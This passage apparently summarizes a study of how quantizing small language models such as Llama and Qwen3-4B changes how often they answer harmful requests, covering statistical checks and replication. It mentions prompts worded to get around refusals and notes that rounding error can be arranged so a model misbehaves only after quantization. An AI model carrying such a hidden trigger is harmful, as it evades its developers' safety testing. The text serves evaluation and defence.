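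The harmful prompts should also include some that the original answers only part of the time. *QuantiBias* argues that models refuse openly harmful requests by a wide margin, so rounding rarely changes those refusals. Llama's results are consistent with this. Its 4-bit build answered 4.4% of the 562 harmful requests without a supplied opening, and the original answered 6.4%. The drop was much larger on the prompts worded to get around refusals.

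### Confirming a shift before acting on it

A developer who compares many builds will find some apparent shifts by chance. Llama's Q8_0 build answered 2.8 percentage points fewer prompts than the original, with a p-value of 0.027. But this was the most extreme of four comparisons, and correcting for the number of comparisons raises the p-value to 0.11.

Testing on new prompts helps check whether a difference appears again. On the first 200 prompts, the 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B answered 10.0 points more than the original (p < 0.001). On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction. Llama's drop also shrank, from 14.5 to 10.3 points, but remained clear.

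Kaya's results cover three small models that always chose the most likely next word and, in most tests, stopped after 128 tokens (words or parts of words). The results don't predict which way another model will shift, and Kaya found no measurement that reliably identifies the builds that will shift. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction, and otherwise comparing each build with its original. Someone can also deliberately arrange the rounding error so that a model misbehaves only after quantization, so the developer must test the released build itself.
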